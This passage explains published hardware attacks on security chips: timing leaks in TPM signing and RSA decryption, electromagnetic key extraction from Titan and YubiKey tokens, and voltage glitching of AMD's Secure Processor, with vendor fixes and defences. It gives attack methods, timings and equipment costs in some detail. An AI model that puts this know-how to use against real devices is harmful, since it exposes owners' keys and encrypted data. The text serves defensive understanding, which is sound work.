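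The five-hour figure is also an estimate. The researchers recorded about 198,000 connections, which takes roughly a day at 139 a minute, then calculated that 44,032 would have been enough. They ran the lattice step many times on random selections of the signatures, because some signatures had nonces that were not short, and including even one of these could make an attempt fail.

The attacker and the server were on the same local network, joined by one switch. Moghimi compares the 1.11 milliseconds saved per group with an average round trip of 0.7 milliseconds on such a network and 19 milliseconds to a public server on the internet. Variation in delay from one reply to the next can obscure the timing difference, and it usually grows with distance. A constant delay doesn't obscure it, because it adds the same amount to every measurement. The experiment therefore supports an attack from nearby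 but leaves open how well one would work across the internet.

### Vendors' fixes for TPM-Fail

The researchers reported the Intel flaw, CVE-2019-11090, on 1 February 2019. Within two weeks, Intel replied that the TPM firmware contained an outdated version of Intel's cryptographic library. Some of the same researchers had reported timing leaks in that library in June 2018, and Intel had published a vulnerability notice for it that December. Intel released corrected TPM firmware on 12 November 2019.

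ST received the report of its flaw, CVE-2019-16863, in May 2019 and had a corrected version by September, which the researchers tested and found resistant to their attack. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ST's TPM firmware update* refers owners to their computer's manufacturer for the new firmware, with links for Lenovo, Dell, Panasonic and HPE. According to STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation*, the updates also passed a new security evaluation.

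The usual fix is to make signing take the same time for every nonce. In the meantime, software outside the TPM can help by delaying each reply until a fixed time has passed. However, the right delay differs between TPMs, and an intruder who controls the operating system can remove it. Monitoring can catch an attacker who requests thousands of signatures in a row, but may miss one who spreads them out or mixes them with normal traffic.

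Unlike owners affected by ROCA, an owner could keep the old key after the update, provided nobody had already timed signatures made with it. Few owners could have been sure that nobody had, since the attack consists of ordinary signing requests.

### Two flaws in the code that TPM makers share

The Trusted Computing Group publishes sample code, known as the reference code, with its TPM 2.0 standard. On 11 August 2026 it disclosed two flaws, both found by Intel researchers, in every revision up to the 2025 version. Either flaw lets an attacker forge attestations without having to extract a private key from the chip.

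CVE-2026-6727 is a timing leak in RSA decryption. Before RSA encryption, a scheme called OAEP mixes the message with random data and pads it to a fixed size. The TPM checks this padding after decryption, and how long the check took depended on the decrypted data. An attacker who has captured an encrypted message can send the TPM altered versions of it and time the replies, choosing each alteration based on the previous results. Each attempt reveals about one bit of the original message. Cryptographers call this Manger's attack.

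The damage depends on what the captured message contained. It may be the encrypted challenge that a certificate authority sends before it certifies a new attestation key. An attacker who recovers the answer through the timing leak can get the authority to certify a key made on another computer, then sign any report with that key. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) lists two other kinds of message at risk. One contains a private key that its owner encrypted to move it into the TPM. The other contains the secret that protects a session between a program and the TPM, which an attacker could use to intercept and alter their exchange.

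CVE-2026-6726 is a memory-reuse flaw, not a timing leak. The reference code stored keys and unfinished hash calculations in the same area of memory and did not fully erase a space before reusing it. According to Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), an attacker could use the leftover data to make the TPM attest to a key that was never inside it. The attacker would again have a valid certificate for an attestation key they control.

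An attacker needs privileged access to the machine to exploit either flaw, according to the CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability notice *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026). Both flaws are therefore harder to reach than the one that exposed the VPN server's key.

The notice covers 37 vendors. AMD and Intel confirmed that both flaws affect them, and four others reported that they were not affected. The other 31, including Infineon, Nuvoton, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, were still listed as "unknown" on 12 August.

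AMD and Intel have both confirmed that server hardware is affected. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists the Epyc 4004 and 4005 server processors, along with many desktop and laptop models. AMD had sent computer makers corrected firmware for both Epyc lines by the end of May. Intel (2026) lists fifth-generation Xeon processors and several older server platforms in its advisory on the object-reuse bug.

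ST's chips do not have the object-reuse bug, according to STMicroelectronics' *Inapplicability statement of TCGVRT0010 for STSAFE-TPM products*. Some have the timing leak, including the model that Moghimi and colleagues broke in 2019. For that model, STMicroelectronics' *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) lists no firmware fix, only measures the surrounding system can take. A later series can receive an update, and ST's newest TPMs are not affected.

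The maintainers of libtpms, a software TPM partly built on the reference code, had already fixed the object-reuse bug under a 2021 vulnerability number, but the reference code kept it for another five years. Intel's TPM had a similar problem in 2019, when it ran an outdated library with a mistake that programmers had already corrected elsewhere.

### A time limit as a defence

TPM firmware updates are slow to reach machines because the chip maker has to write them and the computer maker has to adapt them, and some chips will never receive one. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) describes a defence against the timing leak that the verifier can apply alone in the meantime, or when no update is coming. The verifier sets a deadline for answering the encrypted challenge, which a genuine TPM can do with one decryption, whereas the attacker needs about one for every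 bit.

In the group's example, the fastest affected TPM takes 100 milliseconds for an operation with a 2,048-bit RSA key. A deadline of 100 seconds leaves time for 1,000 operations, which reveal at most 1,000 of the padded block's 2,048 bits, or 49 percent. Recovering all of them would take 205 seconds. OAEP mixes the message through the whole block, so half of the block is of little use to the attacker. An honest machine still has a thousand times as long as it needs.

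To allow more time, a verifier can send several challenges at once. A TPM normally handles one command at a time, so ten challenges would take the attacker about 34 minutes and an honest TPM one second.

The right deadline depends on the chip. ST estimates that an attack on its TPMs takes around two hours and recommends a limit far below that. In 2019, Moghimi and colleagues found that one RSA signature on the older ST model took 920 million processor cycles, a little under half a second. At that speed, an attack that needs one operation per bit would take about 15 minutes for 2,048 bits. ST may be assuming that an attacker must repeat measurements to remove noise, but a cautious verifier would start from the shorter time.

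Deadlines protect only live challenges, because an attacker who has recorded an encrypted private key on its way to a TPM can take days to decrypt it. The Trusted Computing Group's main advice is therefore to switch from RSA endorsement keys to elliptic-curve ones, which the leak does not affect and which have been common in PCs for years. Owners of the older ST model who also use ECDSA for their attestation keys need the 2019 update.

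Certificate authorities have a stronger defence against the object-reuse bug. They can change how they certify keys so that the process reveals when a key came from outside the TPM, even on unpatched machines. For TPMs that had the timing leak, the group recommends revoking all attestation keys after the update and issuing new certificates. It also warns that some TPMs accept older firmware again after an update, so verifiers should check these TPMs repeatedly. Some newer TPMs can tie a key to the firmware version, which makes the check easier.

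### Attacks from the host and from nearby machines

Before Intel's 2019 update, an intruder with administrator rights could copy a key from a TPM in about four minutes, although the TPM was meant to protect its keys from such an intruder. If the key was used for attestation, the intruder could have kept forging reports even after the owner reinstalled the system.

Moghimi and colleagues did not test any rack servers, and the speed of the attack could differ there. But the 2026 flaws do affect server processors, and the attacker uses a similar method, running software on the host and sending the TPM ordinary commands. As with ROCA, locks and guards do not stop the attack, and the attacker can run the same program on every server with that TPM. An intelligence service that has broken into a data centre's management system could do so on thousands of machines at once.

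Attacks over the network are harder because the server has to sign something for each client with an elliptic-curve key in a leaky TPM, and the connection has to be steady. Moghimi and colleagues point out that connections inside a cloud provider's network tend to be faster and more stable than most, so an attacker might rent a machine near the target. An operator who watches the logs could notice 44,000 abandoned connections in five hours, but an attacker could spread them over a month by making one a minute. A state attacker can wait that long for a key that remains valid for years.

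## How were signing keys read from the Titan Security Key and the YubiKey by their electromagnetic emissions?

The Titan Security Key is a small login token that Google began selling in 2018. Google's servers contain a different chip, also called Titan, which this attack did not involve. The token stores its keys in the A700X, a secure element made by the Dutch company NXP. The A700X doesn't skip the leading zeros of a nonce, so the timing method that worked on TPMs would have failed against it. Roche, Lomné and colleagues (2021), in *A Side Journey To Titan*, recovered a private key by measuring the magnetic field just above the chip while it signed.

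In 2024 Roche extracted a key from a YubiKey 5 in a similar way. Infineon makes that token's chip, and the flaw, called EUCLEAK, also appears to affect Infineon's TPMs.

### Borrowing a token for a day

A login token creates a new ECDSA key pair for each account. It gives the website the public key, and at each login it signs a random challenge from the site. Someone who has stolen the password still can't log in without the token.

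Roche and colleagues consider an attacker who has the password to an account and can take the token for a few hours. The attacker uses the password to get the data the token needs to select that account's key, then requests thousands of signatures and measures the token's emissions during each one. The attacker can return the token before computing the key from these measurements. With the key, the attacker can sign in to the account while the owner's token still works. Other accounts use different keys, so the attacker has to repeat the measurements for each.

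### Practising on a chip with known keys

Current flows briefly whenever a circuit in a chip switches between 0 and 1, so the pattern of currents depends on the data. Every current has a magnetic field. When that field changes, it produces a current in any nearby conductor (Kondziela, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, NCC Group, 2025). The attacker uses a loop of wire about half a millimetre across as a probe to pick up this signal. An oscilloscope records the probe's voltage over time, and this recording is called a trace.

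The main stages of a signature are easy to see in a trace, but the nonce is not. To learn which details of the trace depend on the nonce, researchers need traces of signatures whose nonces they already know. They can't get these from the token, because calculating a nonce from its signature requires the private key, which the token never outputs.

The researchers therefore looked through NXP's data sheets and public certification reports for a similar chip in a product they could control. They found a smart card that anyone can load programs onto, and named it Rhea. They gave the card private keys they had chosen and used them to calculate the nonce behind each signature.

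Unlike the token, Rhea could also check signatures. Checking a signature involves no secrets, so the card ran a faster version of the calculation without some of the usual protections. The researchers used traces of this version to learn how NXP's program worked.

### What leaked about the nonce

As in TPM-Fail, the target was the multiplication that produces r. NXP's program splits the binary digits of the nonce k into an upper and a lower half and takes one bit from each half at every step, which makes 128 steps for a 256-bit nonce. In each step it doubles a running total and then adds one of three stored points on the curve, here called A, B and C:

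| Upper bit | Lower bit | Point added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 1 | C |
| 0 | 0 | A, B or C at random, with the result thrown away |

The last row shows a defence. When both bits are 0 there is nothing to add, but a missing addition would show up in the trace, so the chip performs a dummy addition. It uses A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each.

The heights of four peaks in each step of the signal differed slightly depending on which point the chip was using, and this was the leak. If the chip was using A, the upper bit had to be 0, whether the A was genuine or a dummy.

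For example, the short nonce 01001101 has the halves 0100 and 1101, which give the bit pairs 01, 11, 00 and 01. The chip adds A, then C, then a random point (here A), then A again. An attacker who sees A, C, A, A knows that the first, third and fourth bits of the upper half are 0. The C could be genuine or a dummy, so the attacker learns nothing certain about either bit in that pair.

A B would show that the lower bit is 0, but the signal that separates lower bits was too weak to use. The researchers therefore collected only zeros, and only from the upper half of each nonce.

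The researchers took several months to find the four peaks. The chip also inserts small random delays, so they had to line up the steps from different traces before comparing them. Software then sorted the steps into two groups by signal shape, without using any known nonces. A should appear in three-eighths of all steps, so an attacker can judge from the group sizes whether the sorting has worked, even without knowing the key.

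The 4,000 signatures measured on Rhea contained 512,000 steps. The researchers kept about 110,000 zeros that the software had identified with high confidence, and 99 percent of them were correct.

### From scattered zeros to the private key

That is about 27 known bits per nonce, far more than the four that were enough in TPM-Fail. But most of these zeros stand alone among unknown bits. The lattice calculation has to treat each unknown stretch as a separate number, so an isolated zero adds more uncertainty than it removes. The researchers therefore used only nonces with at least five known zeros in a row.

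| | Rhea smart card | Titan Security Key |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Chosen by the researchers | Unknown to them |
| Signatures measured | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Measuring time | About 4 hours | About 6 hours |
| Usable nonces | 180 | 156 |
| Errors among them | 5 | 7 |

For both devices, the researchers picked 80 usable nonces at random, ran the lattice calculation for about 100 seconds, and tried another 80 if it did not find the key. Both attacks succeeded after a few tens of attempts.

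The attack on the Titan token may have involved some luck. In simulations, 80 error-free nonces revealed the key only about half the time. A random 80 of the token's 156 nonces would avoid all seven errors about once in 180 draws. If a single error always spoils an attempt, an attacker should expect to need about 350 attempts, which would take ten hours on one computer and still be a small part of the work.

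*A Side Journey to Titan* (Lomne and Roche, 2021), the first version of the study, mentions a better lattice algorithm that always succeeded in simulation with 60 correct nonces. By the same arithmetic, it would need about 33 attempts on the Titan data.

The attack needed fewer signatures than the researchers had expected. They traced this to n, the fixed number in the signing equation. On the curve these tokens use, the upper half of n in binary is mostly long runs of ones and zeros. In simulations, the attack worked much better when the known zeros were in the same positions as those runs, and NXP's chip happened to leak most clearly in that half. Roche and colleagues could not explain why this overlap helped.

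### Opening and returning the token

The researchers softened the token's glued plastic case with hot air, cut it open, and used acid to remove the package over the chip, which still worked afterwards. They estimate that an attacker repeating the work would need the token for less than ten hours: two to prepare it, one to set up the equipment, six to measure its emissions, and one to reassemble the token. The equipment cost about $12,000.

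The last of those hours is the least certain, because the researchers had not found a way to open the case without damaging it, and an owner might notice the damage. They also extracted only one key from a Titan token, which proves that the attack works but not how often it would succeed across many tokens.

NXP confirmed to the researchers that the flaw affected its elliptic-curve library up to version 2.9 on two families of chips. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2021-3011*, also lists the YubiKey Neo, four tokens from the Chinese company Feitian and a number of smart cards. Roche and colleagues suggest that the library either add a random multiple of n to each nonce, which changes the nonce's bits without changing the result, or put a stored point into a new random form each time it uses one. They expect the second repair to remove the leak completely.

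### How long an inversion takes

EUCLEAK comes from a later step in the signature, the calculation of s, for which the chip needs the inverse of the nonce, k⁻¹. Infineon's library finds the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions in which each remainder becomes the next divisor. With n = 101 and k = 19, the series is

- 101 = 5 × 19 + 6
- 19 = 3 × 6 + 1
- 6 = 6 × 1 + 0

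With k = 18 it takes six divisions, with quotients 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, instead of the three needed for k = 19. The running time therefore depends on the nonce. The quotients also determine the nonce completely. For k = 19 they are 5, 3 and 6, and 5 + 1/(3 + 1/6) is 101/19, whose denominator is the nonce.

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) found that on Infineon's chips each division took longer when one number had many more binary digits than the other. The duration of a division therefore gives the approximate size of its quotient, and smaller timing differences within the division reveal more about it. A clock outside the chip would measure only the total time, but an electromagnetic trace shows each division.

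Roche uses these times to recover the number that the chip is inverting. He guesses its leading digits, which determine the first few divisions, then calculates how long those divisions should take and discards guesses that don't fit the trace. He extends the remaining guesses by a few digits and repeats the check until he knows the whole number.

### A mask that was too short

Infineon's library used a defence called masking. Before the inversion, the chip multiplied the nonce k by a random number m, called the mask. It then inverted m·k and multiplied the result by m, which still gives k⁻¹. An attacker who reads the divisions learns m·k instead of k. If m is as long as the nonce, that product reveals nothing about k.

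Infineon's mask had only 32 bits and was always odd, which leaves about 2 billion possibilities. In the small example, suppose k = 19 and m = 5. The chip inverts their product, 95, which the attacker reads from the trace. If the mask can only be 1, 3, 5 or 7, the nonce must be 95, 99, 19 or 28. The attacker computes r for each of these, and only 19 gives the r in the signature.

An attacker could try all 2 billion masks in the same way, but Roche used a shortcut that takes roughly the square root of that effort and finishes in seconds. Because of this shortcut, doubling the mask to 64 bits would not have been enough. Roche recommends a mask as long as the nonce.

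The attack on the Titan token needed thousands of signatures because each one revealed only a few bits of its nonce. EUCLEAK recovers a whole nonce from one good trace, which is enough to compute the private key.

### Five minutes with a YubiKey

Roche again practised on an open smart card, the Feitian A22, which contains a chip from the same Infineon family as the YubiKey 5. The card was cheap and easy to buy. He then recorded 200 signatures from a YubiKey 5Ci in about five minutes and chose the six traces that looked easiest to read. Five of the six gave the private key, and the sixth failed because he had misread two of its divisions.

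The computing and analysis took about 24 hours. Most of that time went into comparing signal shapes by hand, and Roche thinks automation could bring the total below an hour. All five successes were against the same key on the same token, so they provide little evidence of how well the attack would work on other units.

The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey measurements, Roche used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, though he is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough.

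The YubiKey attack also does less damage than the one on the Titan token. The attacker has to open the plastic case but can leave the chip's package intact and hold the probe just above it. Roche estimates that the attacker would need the token for less than an hour, provided there is a reliable way to open and close the case, which he did not work on.

### Infineon's newer chips and TPMs

Roche next tested two newer Infineon products on development boards: the Optiga Trust M, a secure element for connected devices, and the Optiga TPM. He did not extract a private key from either.

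On the Trust M, he found the same timing differences while the chip checked signatures, a calculation that uses no mask. He could not determine the length of the mask used in signing. The evidence from the TPM was weaker because the signal was faint, and he could show only that the number of divisions matched the algorithm. He wrote that this did not prove the leak was still usable.

When Roche told Infineon that he considered its newer chips vulnerable, the company neither confirmed nor denied it. By July 2024 Infineon had a working patch that makes the mask as long as the nonce. The newer chips would not have needed this patch if their mask had already been that long.

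Later events support Roche's conclusion about the TPMs. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued new certificates for three Infineon TPM products with updated software that fixes EUCLEAK, according to heise online's German news report *EUCLEAK*. The BSI added that some other affected products may not be updatable. The vulnerable code had been in Infineon's chips for about 14 years and had passed about 80 security evaluations.

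NinjaLab, the French company where Roche works, lists every Infineon TPM version that existed at the time as affected. The official vulnerability entry, republished by Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE as *CVE-2024-45678* (2024), names only Yubico's products but adds that other uses of Infineon's library may also be affected. An operator who searches such entries for a server's TPM could easily miss the problem.

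### An attempt to reproduce EUCLEAK

In late 2024 someone asked NCC Group to repeat the YubiKey attack, and its engineers had two weeks to do it. They could not get a commercial probe in time, so they bent a loop from thin cable under a microscope and protected it with copper tube from discarded heating equipment. Problems with the amplifiers, the oscilloscope and the device that simulated a finger's touch took up much of their time.

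The team captured the signal and could see the inversion in it, but the traces were not yet clear enough to recover a key when time ran out. When the company published the work in October 2025, Kondziela called it a successful replication of the attack, but the team had replicated only the signal capture.

Roche's project spanned two years, with long breaks, and he gave it up in 2023 before returning to it. With his report as a guide, a team at NCC Group got as far as the signal in two weeks, using largely improvised equipment. The remaining work needs skill in analysing data, and their experiment didn't show how long that would take.

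### The makers' replies

According to *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys*, a news article from the security company PortSwigger, Google argued that the Titan attack needs physical access, expensive equipment, custom software and considerable skill, while the token is mainly meant to stop remote attackers. Google acknowledged the research but paid no reward, because the flaw was in NXP's chip.

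Yubico takes a similar position in its *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024). It rates the flaw as moderate and points out that an attacker must have the token, know which account to target, and in some cases know a password or PIN as well. It advises owners to keep hold of their tokens and to remove a lost one from their accounts promptly. YubiKeys cannot receive new firmware, so older ones remain vulnerable, and Yubico has no replacement programme. Tokens with firmware 5.7 or later use Yubico's own library instead of Infineon's.

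These replies are reasonable for most owners of login tokens, because a remote attacker who sends phishing emails can't hold a probe over the token. The researchers behind both attacks say that using an affected token is still safer than using none.

Websites can also limit the use of a copied key. Each token counts its signatures and includes the count in every reply. Once the owner and the attacker have both logged in, the counts conflict and the site can lock the account. Google cites this defence, but Lomne and Roche point out that every website has to implement it and that the attacker may still get one login.

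Steven Murdoch, a security engineering professor quoted by PortSwigger, considered the Titan attack irrelevant for most users but a risk where someone wants to turn brief access to a token into lasting access unnoticed. In *Cloning Google Titan 2FA keys* (Schneier on Security, 2021), the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects a press report's suggestion that only a state would use the attack, and only against its most valuable targets.

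### The same attacks on a server's chip

The makers' advice works less well for a server. Yubico relies on owners to notice when a token is missing, but a company that rents a server in another firm's building never had possession of the machine. Couriers and suppliers handle a server before it arrives, and technicians may take it away for repair, so a few hours in a laboratory could look like an ordinary delay.

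A copied attestation key is also more useful to an attacker than a copied login key. A website still requires a password and can compare signature counts to detect a copy, but an attestation verifier may have no similar second check.

A server is harder to attack than a token in one respect. The attacker needs the chip to produce signatures, and an owner can restrict a TPM key with a password or allow its use only when particular software is running. The YubiHSM 2, a small device that stores signing keys for servers, also contained the flawed library, but Yubico says an attacker with physical possession of one still needs a separate authentication key to make it sign anything.

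No published attack has extracted a key from a TPM in a working server by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. Roche used a development board, and even there the signal was faint. Many other components on a server motherboard also emit signals, but an attacker could learn to deal with them beforehand on a server of the same model.

Both attacks relied on preparation with smart cards that anyone could buy. NXP and Infineon kept their designs secret, but Roche and his colleagues worked them out from the cards' emissions. They completed the attack on Rhea on 29 June 2020 and the one on the Titan token three days later. In EUCLEAK, the attack on the YubiKey followed 15 days after the one on the practice card. For Infineon's TPM, Roche ordered an evaluation kit from an electronics distributor. An intelligence service could prepare in the same way for most of the security chips in a data centre.

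Unlike ROCA or TPM-Fail, an electromagnetic attack requires someone, however practiced, to place a probe over each chip and measure each key separately. Even at an hour per server, a team working day and night would need almost 14 months to attack ten thousand servers. A state would more likely choose a few servers whose keys are worth the effort.

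## How does a brief drop in voltage take over AMD's Secure Processor?

Voltage glitching makes a chip malfunction by briefly lowering its supply voltage, whereas the attacks in the earlier sections recovered keys from chips that were working normally. In 2021 Buhren and Jacob used glitching to make AMD's Secure Processor accept firmware they had signed themselves. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, the three generations of AMD server processors that could encrypt virtual machines at the time.

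### What the Secure Processor controls

The Secure Processor is an ARM core with its own memory and firmware, and it starts before the main processor cores. It has more privileges than any software on those cores, as Buhren and Jacob told the Black Hat Europe conference.

On servers, the Secure Processor also runs Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), AMD's feature for protecting a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company's software. The memory controller encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, and the Secure Processor hides that key from the hypervisor. Customers can use the Secure Processor's attestation reports to check that their virtual machines have this protection.

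The Secure Processor's firmware is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard, along with the BIOS, the start-up code for the main cores. Anyone with physical access to the board can rewrite that chip, so secure boot has to detect any change. The boot ROM first checks AMD's public key against a stored hash. It then uses that key to verify the Secure Processor's operating system, which in turn verifies the SEV firmware, so the whole chain depends on the first check.

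On Zen 3 servers, AMD also encrypted the operating system and the SEV firmware. Encryption hides the code from people who copy the flash chip but does not protect the hash comparison. Once Buhren and Jacob controlled the Secure Processor, they used its own cryptographic hardware to decrypt both programs.

### Why low voltage makes a chip err

A processor works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, its registers store whatever values the circuits between them have produced. Those circuits are chains of transistors, which switch more slowly when the voltage is low.

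Suppose the clock ticks are one nanosecond apart and the slowest chain of logic gates needs 0.8 nanoseconds to settle. If a drop in voltage stretches that to 1.1 nanoseconds, the register stores a value before the circuit has finished computing it, and the program continues with the wrong value.

The key check is a good target because it ends in a single yes-or-no decision. An attacker can't feasibly construct a different key with the same 256-bit hash as AMD's, but one error after the comparison can make the boot ROM continue when it should stop.

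The attacker needs only that one error. The next signature check runs correctly and passes, because the attacker signed the replacement firmware with the matching private key.

Buhren and Jacob worked out when the processor checks AMD's key by recording its traffic with the flash chip during two starts, one normal and one with a single harmless bit of the key changed. In the normal start, the processor loaded the key, paused briefly, and then went on loading firmware. With the altered key, it loaded nothing more, so the check had to take place during the pause. The attack did not require them to read the boot ROM's code beforehand or to know which instruction had failed.

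### A glitch from the server's own regulator

A modern processor constantly changes its supply voltage to save power or run faster. It sends commands to a voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard. According to Buhren and Jacob, Epyc server boards have one regulator for the main cores and another for other parts of the processor, including the Secure Processor, while Ryzen desktop processors use a single regulator for both.

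The researchers connected a small microcontroller to the wires between the processor and the regulator and sent their own commands, which made the server's own power supply produce the drop. The design builds on VoltPillager, an earlier attack on Intel processors that used the same kind of connection to disturb running protected code. Buhren and Jacob targeted the security core instead, partly because it starts as soon as the processor has power. If a glitch crashes the chip, the attacker can reset it and try again without first starting a virtual machine.

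Before attacking each processor, the researchers had to characterise it by finding out when to lower the voltage and by how much. If the drop is too shallow, nothing happens, and if it is too deep, the chip crashes. About 30 minutes of manual work narrowed the range of timings and depths for each processor. An automatic search then tried random combinations within that range and had its first success in less than six hours on every processor. The researchers used the successes to narrow the range further.

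After that, the attack ran automatically. The microcontroller briefly lowered the voltage, checked whether the processor kept loading firmware, and reset the machine if the processor had stopped. Each attempt took about three seconds, which allowed just over 1,100 attempts an hour. The microcontroller cost about $30, and a device for rewriting the flash chip cost about $12.

| Processor | Successes in all attempts | Overall rate | Successes with final settings | Final rate |
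|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 7281 (Zen 1) | 144 of 110,382 | 0.130% | 36 of 18,309 | 0.197% |
| Epyc 7272 (Zen 2) | 17 of 15,459 | 0.11% | 6 of 3,467 | 0.173% |
| Epyc 72F3 (Zen 3) | 170 of 486,695 | 0.035% | 6 of 4,653 | 0.129% |

These rates are low, but a failed attempt only delays the attacker. Buhren and Jacob report that, with the final settings, the attack took an average of 13.5 minutes to succeed on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. The successes were unevenly spread, so an attack could take much longer.

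The researchers report results for only one processor model of each generation, and the final success rates for Zen 2 and Zen 3 are based on six successes each. The true rates could easily be half or twice those reported, which would change how long the attack takes but not whether it eventually succeeds.

### Reading a protected virtual machine

SEV includes a debugging command that decrypts a virtual machine's memory. Normally the SEV firmware runs it only if the customer allowed debugging when the virtual machine was set up. On a Zen 2 server, Buhren and Jacob installed altered SEV firmware that ignored the customer's choice, so whoever controlled the host could read the memory.

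The customer's attestation check would not reveal this. The report contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, which the attacker has not changed, and the altered firmware can still produce a valid signature. The researchers also extracted the secrets used to derive the Zen 3 processor's endorsement keys, which an attacker can use against other servers.

A glitch's effect lasts only until the next restart, when the boot ROM checks the key again and rejects it. To keep control of a server, the attacker would have to leave the microcontroller connected. It is small enough to fit inside a standard server case, and Buhren and Jacob say that with minor changes it could work without a separate computer. An operator might find the extra wiring during an inspection, or notice that a server took most of an hour to start.

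### From memory encryption to the firmware TPM

The Secure Processor also runs AMD's firmware TPM. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), from the same group at the Technical University of Berlin, used the glitch to extract that TPM's secrets on Ryzen processors, AMD's desktop and laptop line. They tested one Zen 2 and two Zen 3 systems, including a Lenovo laptop. Their parts cost about $195, more than half of it for probes that made soldering unnecessary.

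AMD's firmware TPM keeps its permanent data in the motherboard's flash chip, encrypted with keys derived from a secret unique to each processor. The researchers used the glitch to run a small program on the Secure Processor, which output a value derived from that secret. With this value and a copy of the flash chip's contents, they could decrypt everything the TPM had stored.

AMD tried to keep firmware from reading the secret, but the researchers found a way to read it on Zen 2. AMD closed that route in Zen 3. Firmware still had to be able to use the secret, though, so the researchers had the Zen 3 chip carry out the first step of the calculation and took the result, which worked just as well as the secret itself.

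A TPM can "seal" a disk encryption key, which means it releases the key only if the boot measurements match the expected values. By default, BitLocker relies on sealing alone. The TPM checks the measurements before releasing the key, but doesn't use them to encrypt it. An attacker who can decrypt the TPM's storage can therefore get the key without passing the check, and Jacob and colleagues unlocked a BitLocker disk this way.

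Adding a PIN helps only if the disk encryption software uses the PIN in the encryption itself. BitLocker does, so an attacker still has to guess it, but the TPM no longer limits the number of guesses. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll left the PIN check entirely to the TPM, so the attacker did not need to guess at all. Jacob and colleagues estimated how long BitLocker PINs would last, assuming that people choose them in predictable ways:

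| PIN or password | After the firmware TPM attack | With a discrete TPM limiting guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 10 digits | 33 seconds | 7.3 months |
| 10 characters | 34 minutes | 41 years |
| 20 characters | 2.1 years | 1.3 million years |

A long password is therefore still worth having on a laptop, but it is much less practical on a server, where someone would have to type it after every restart, including restarts for routine security updates.

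With practice, the researchers could complete the attack on an unfamiliar machine in two to three hours. A second attack on the same machine took about 15 minutes and required no glitching, because the secret never changes.

AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, published in August 2023, identifies the flaw as CVE-2023-20589 and rates its severity as high. It lists Ryzen and Athlon products but no Epyc processors. AMD suggested that computer makers whose boards have an additional security controller consider using it as a defence, but offered no firmware fix. The glitch hits code in the boot ROM, which AMD cannot change in processors it has already sold.

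### Which server generations are vulnerable?

Jacob and colleagues expected hardware defences in the next processor generation at the earliest. That generation was Zen 4, and in August 2025 AMD disclosed that researchers had reported a voltage glitch attack on a Zen 4 desktop processor, the Ryzen 8600G. According to AMD, their report was titled "Code Execution on Zen 4 PSP using Voltage Fault Injection". AMD's *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), bulletin AMD-SB-7044, acknowledges that the attack could make faulTPM possible again. The attack could also bypass Platform Secure Boot, which checks that the BIOS carries the computer maker's signature.

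| Server generation | Glitch on the server's Secure Processor | Related findings |
|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | Demonstrated in 2021 | A boot ROM bug lets an attacker in without a glitch |
| Zen 2 | Demonstrated in 2021 | Voltage faults aimed at protected virtual machines (2025) |
| Zen 3 | Demonstrated in 2021 | A software-only attack (2026) and a separate physical attack |
| Zen 4 | No known public demonstration | The glitch on a desktop model (2025) and a separate physical attack |
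| Zen 5 | No known public demonstration | A separate physical attack |

The desktop result is a reason to suspect, but not proof, that Zen 4 servers are vulnerable, since the 2021 attack worked on both the desktop and server lines of every generation up to Zen 3. AMD's *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025), which concerns faults on an Epyc 7272, says that integrity checks in newer Epyc processors "may deter" such attacks, but leaves open whether those checks would protect the boot ROM.

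*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the software-only attack on Zen 3. Shen also reported the separate physical attack, which, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), might let someone with physical access run code on the Secure Processor of Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers. AMD's brief description does not name the method, so it is not evidence that glitching works on the newer chips. Still, operators should not assume that a Zen 5 server is safe in an attacker's hands, at least without the firmware updates that AMD began releasing in November 2025.

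Operators could easily miss the Zen 4 report because *Security is a Priority*, AMD's list of security notices, shows no CVE number for it. A search of the public vulnerability catalogue by number would therefore not find it.

### The promise and the threat model

In its early description of SEV, which Buhren and Jacob quote, AMD promised that even "an administrator with malicious intentions at a cloud data center" could not access data in a hosted virtual machine. Buhren and Jacob conclude that SEV cannot provide this protection, because administrators and maintenance staff may be able to physically reach the machines.

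AMD's answer has been consistent. In 2021 the company said the attack had little practical importance because it requires physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. In its 2023 bulletin, AMD wrote that physical attacks are "not part of the threat protection model" for the affected products, and it took the same position in its 2025 notices.

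The two statements are compatible only if "administrator" means someone who works through software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to the current version of SEV, states explicitly that the customer trusts the company that physically hosts the server not to attack the hardware, but does not trust whoever operates the hypervisor. In most clouds one company does both, so the customer has to trust it with the hardware but not with the hypervisor.

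This arrangement still helps against a hacker who takes over the hypervisor remotely and against most of the cloud company's employees, because they cannot attach wires to the motherboard. It helps much less against a state that can recruit a technician or order the company to cooperate.

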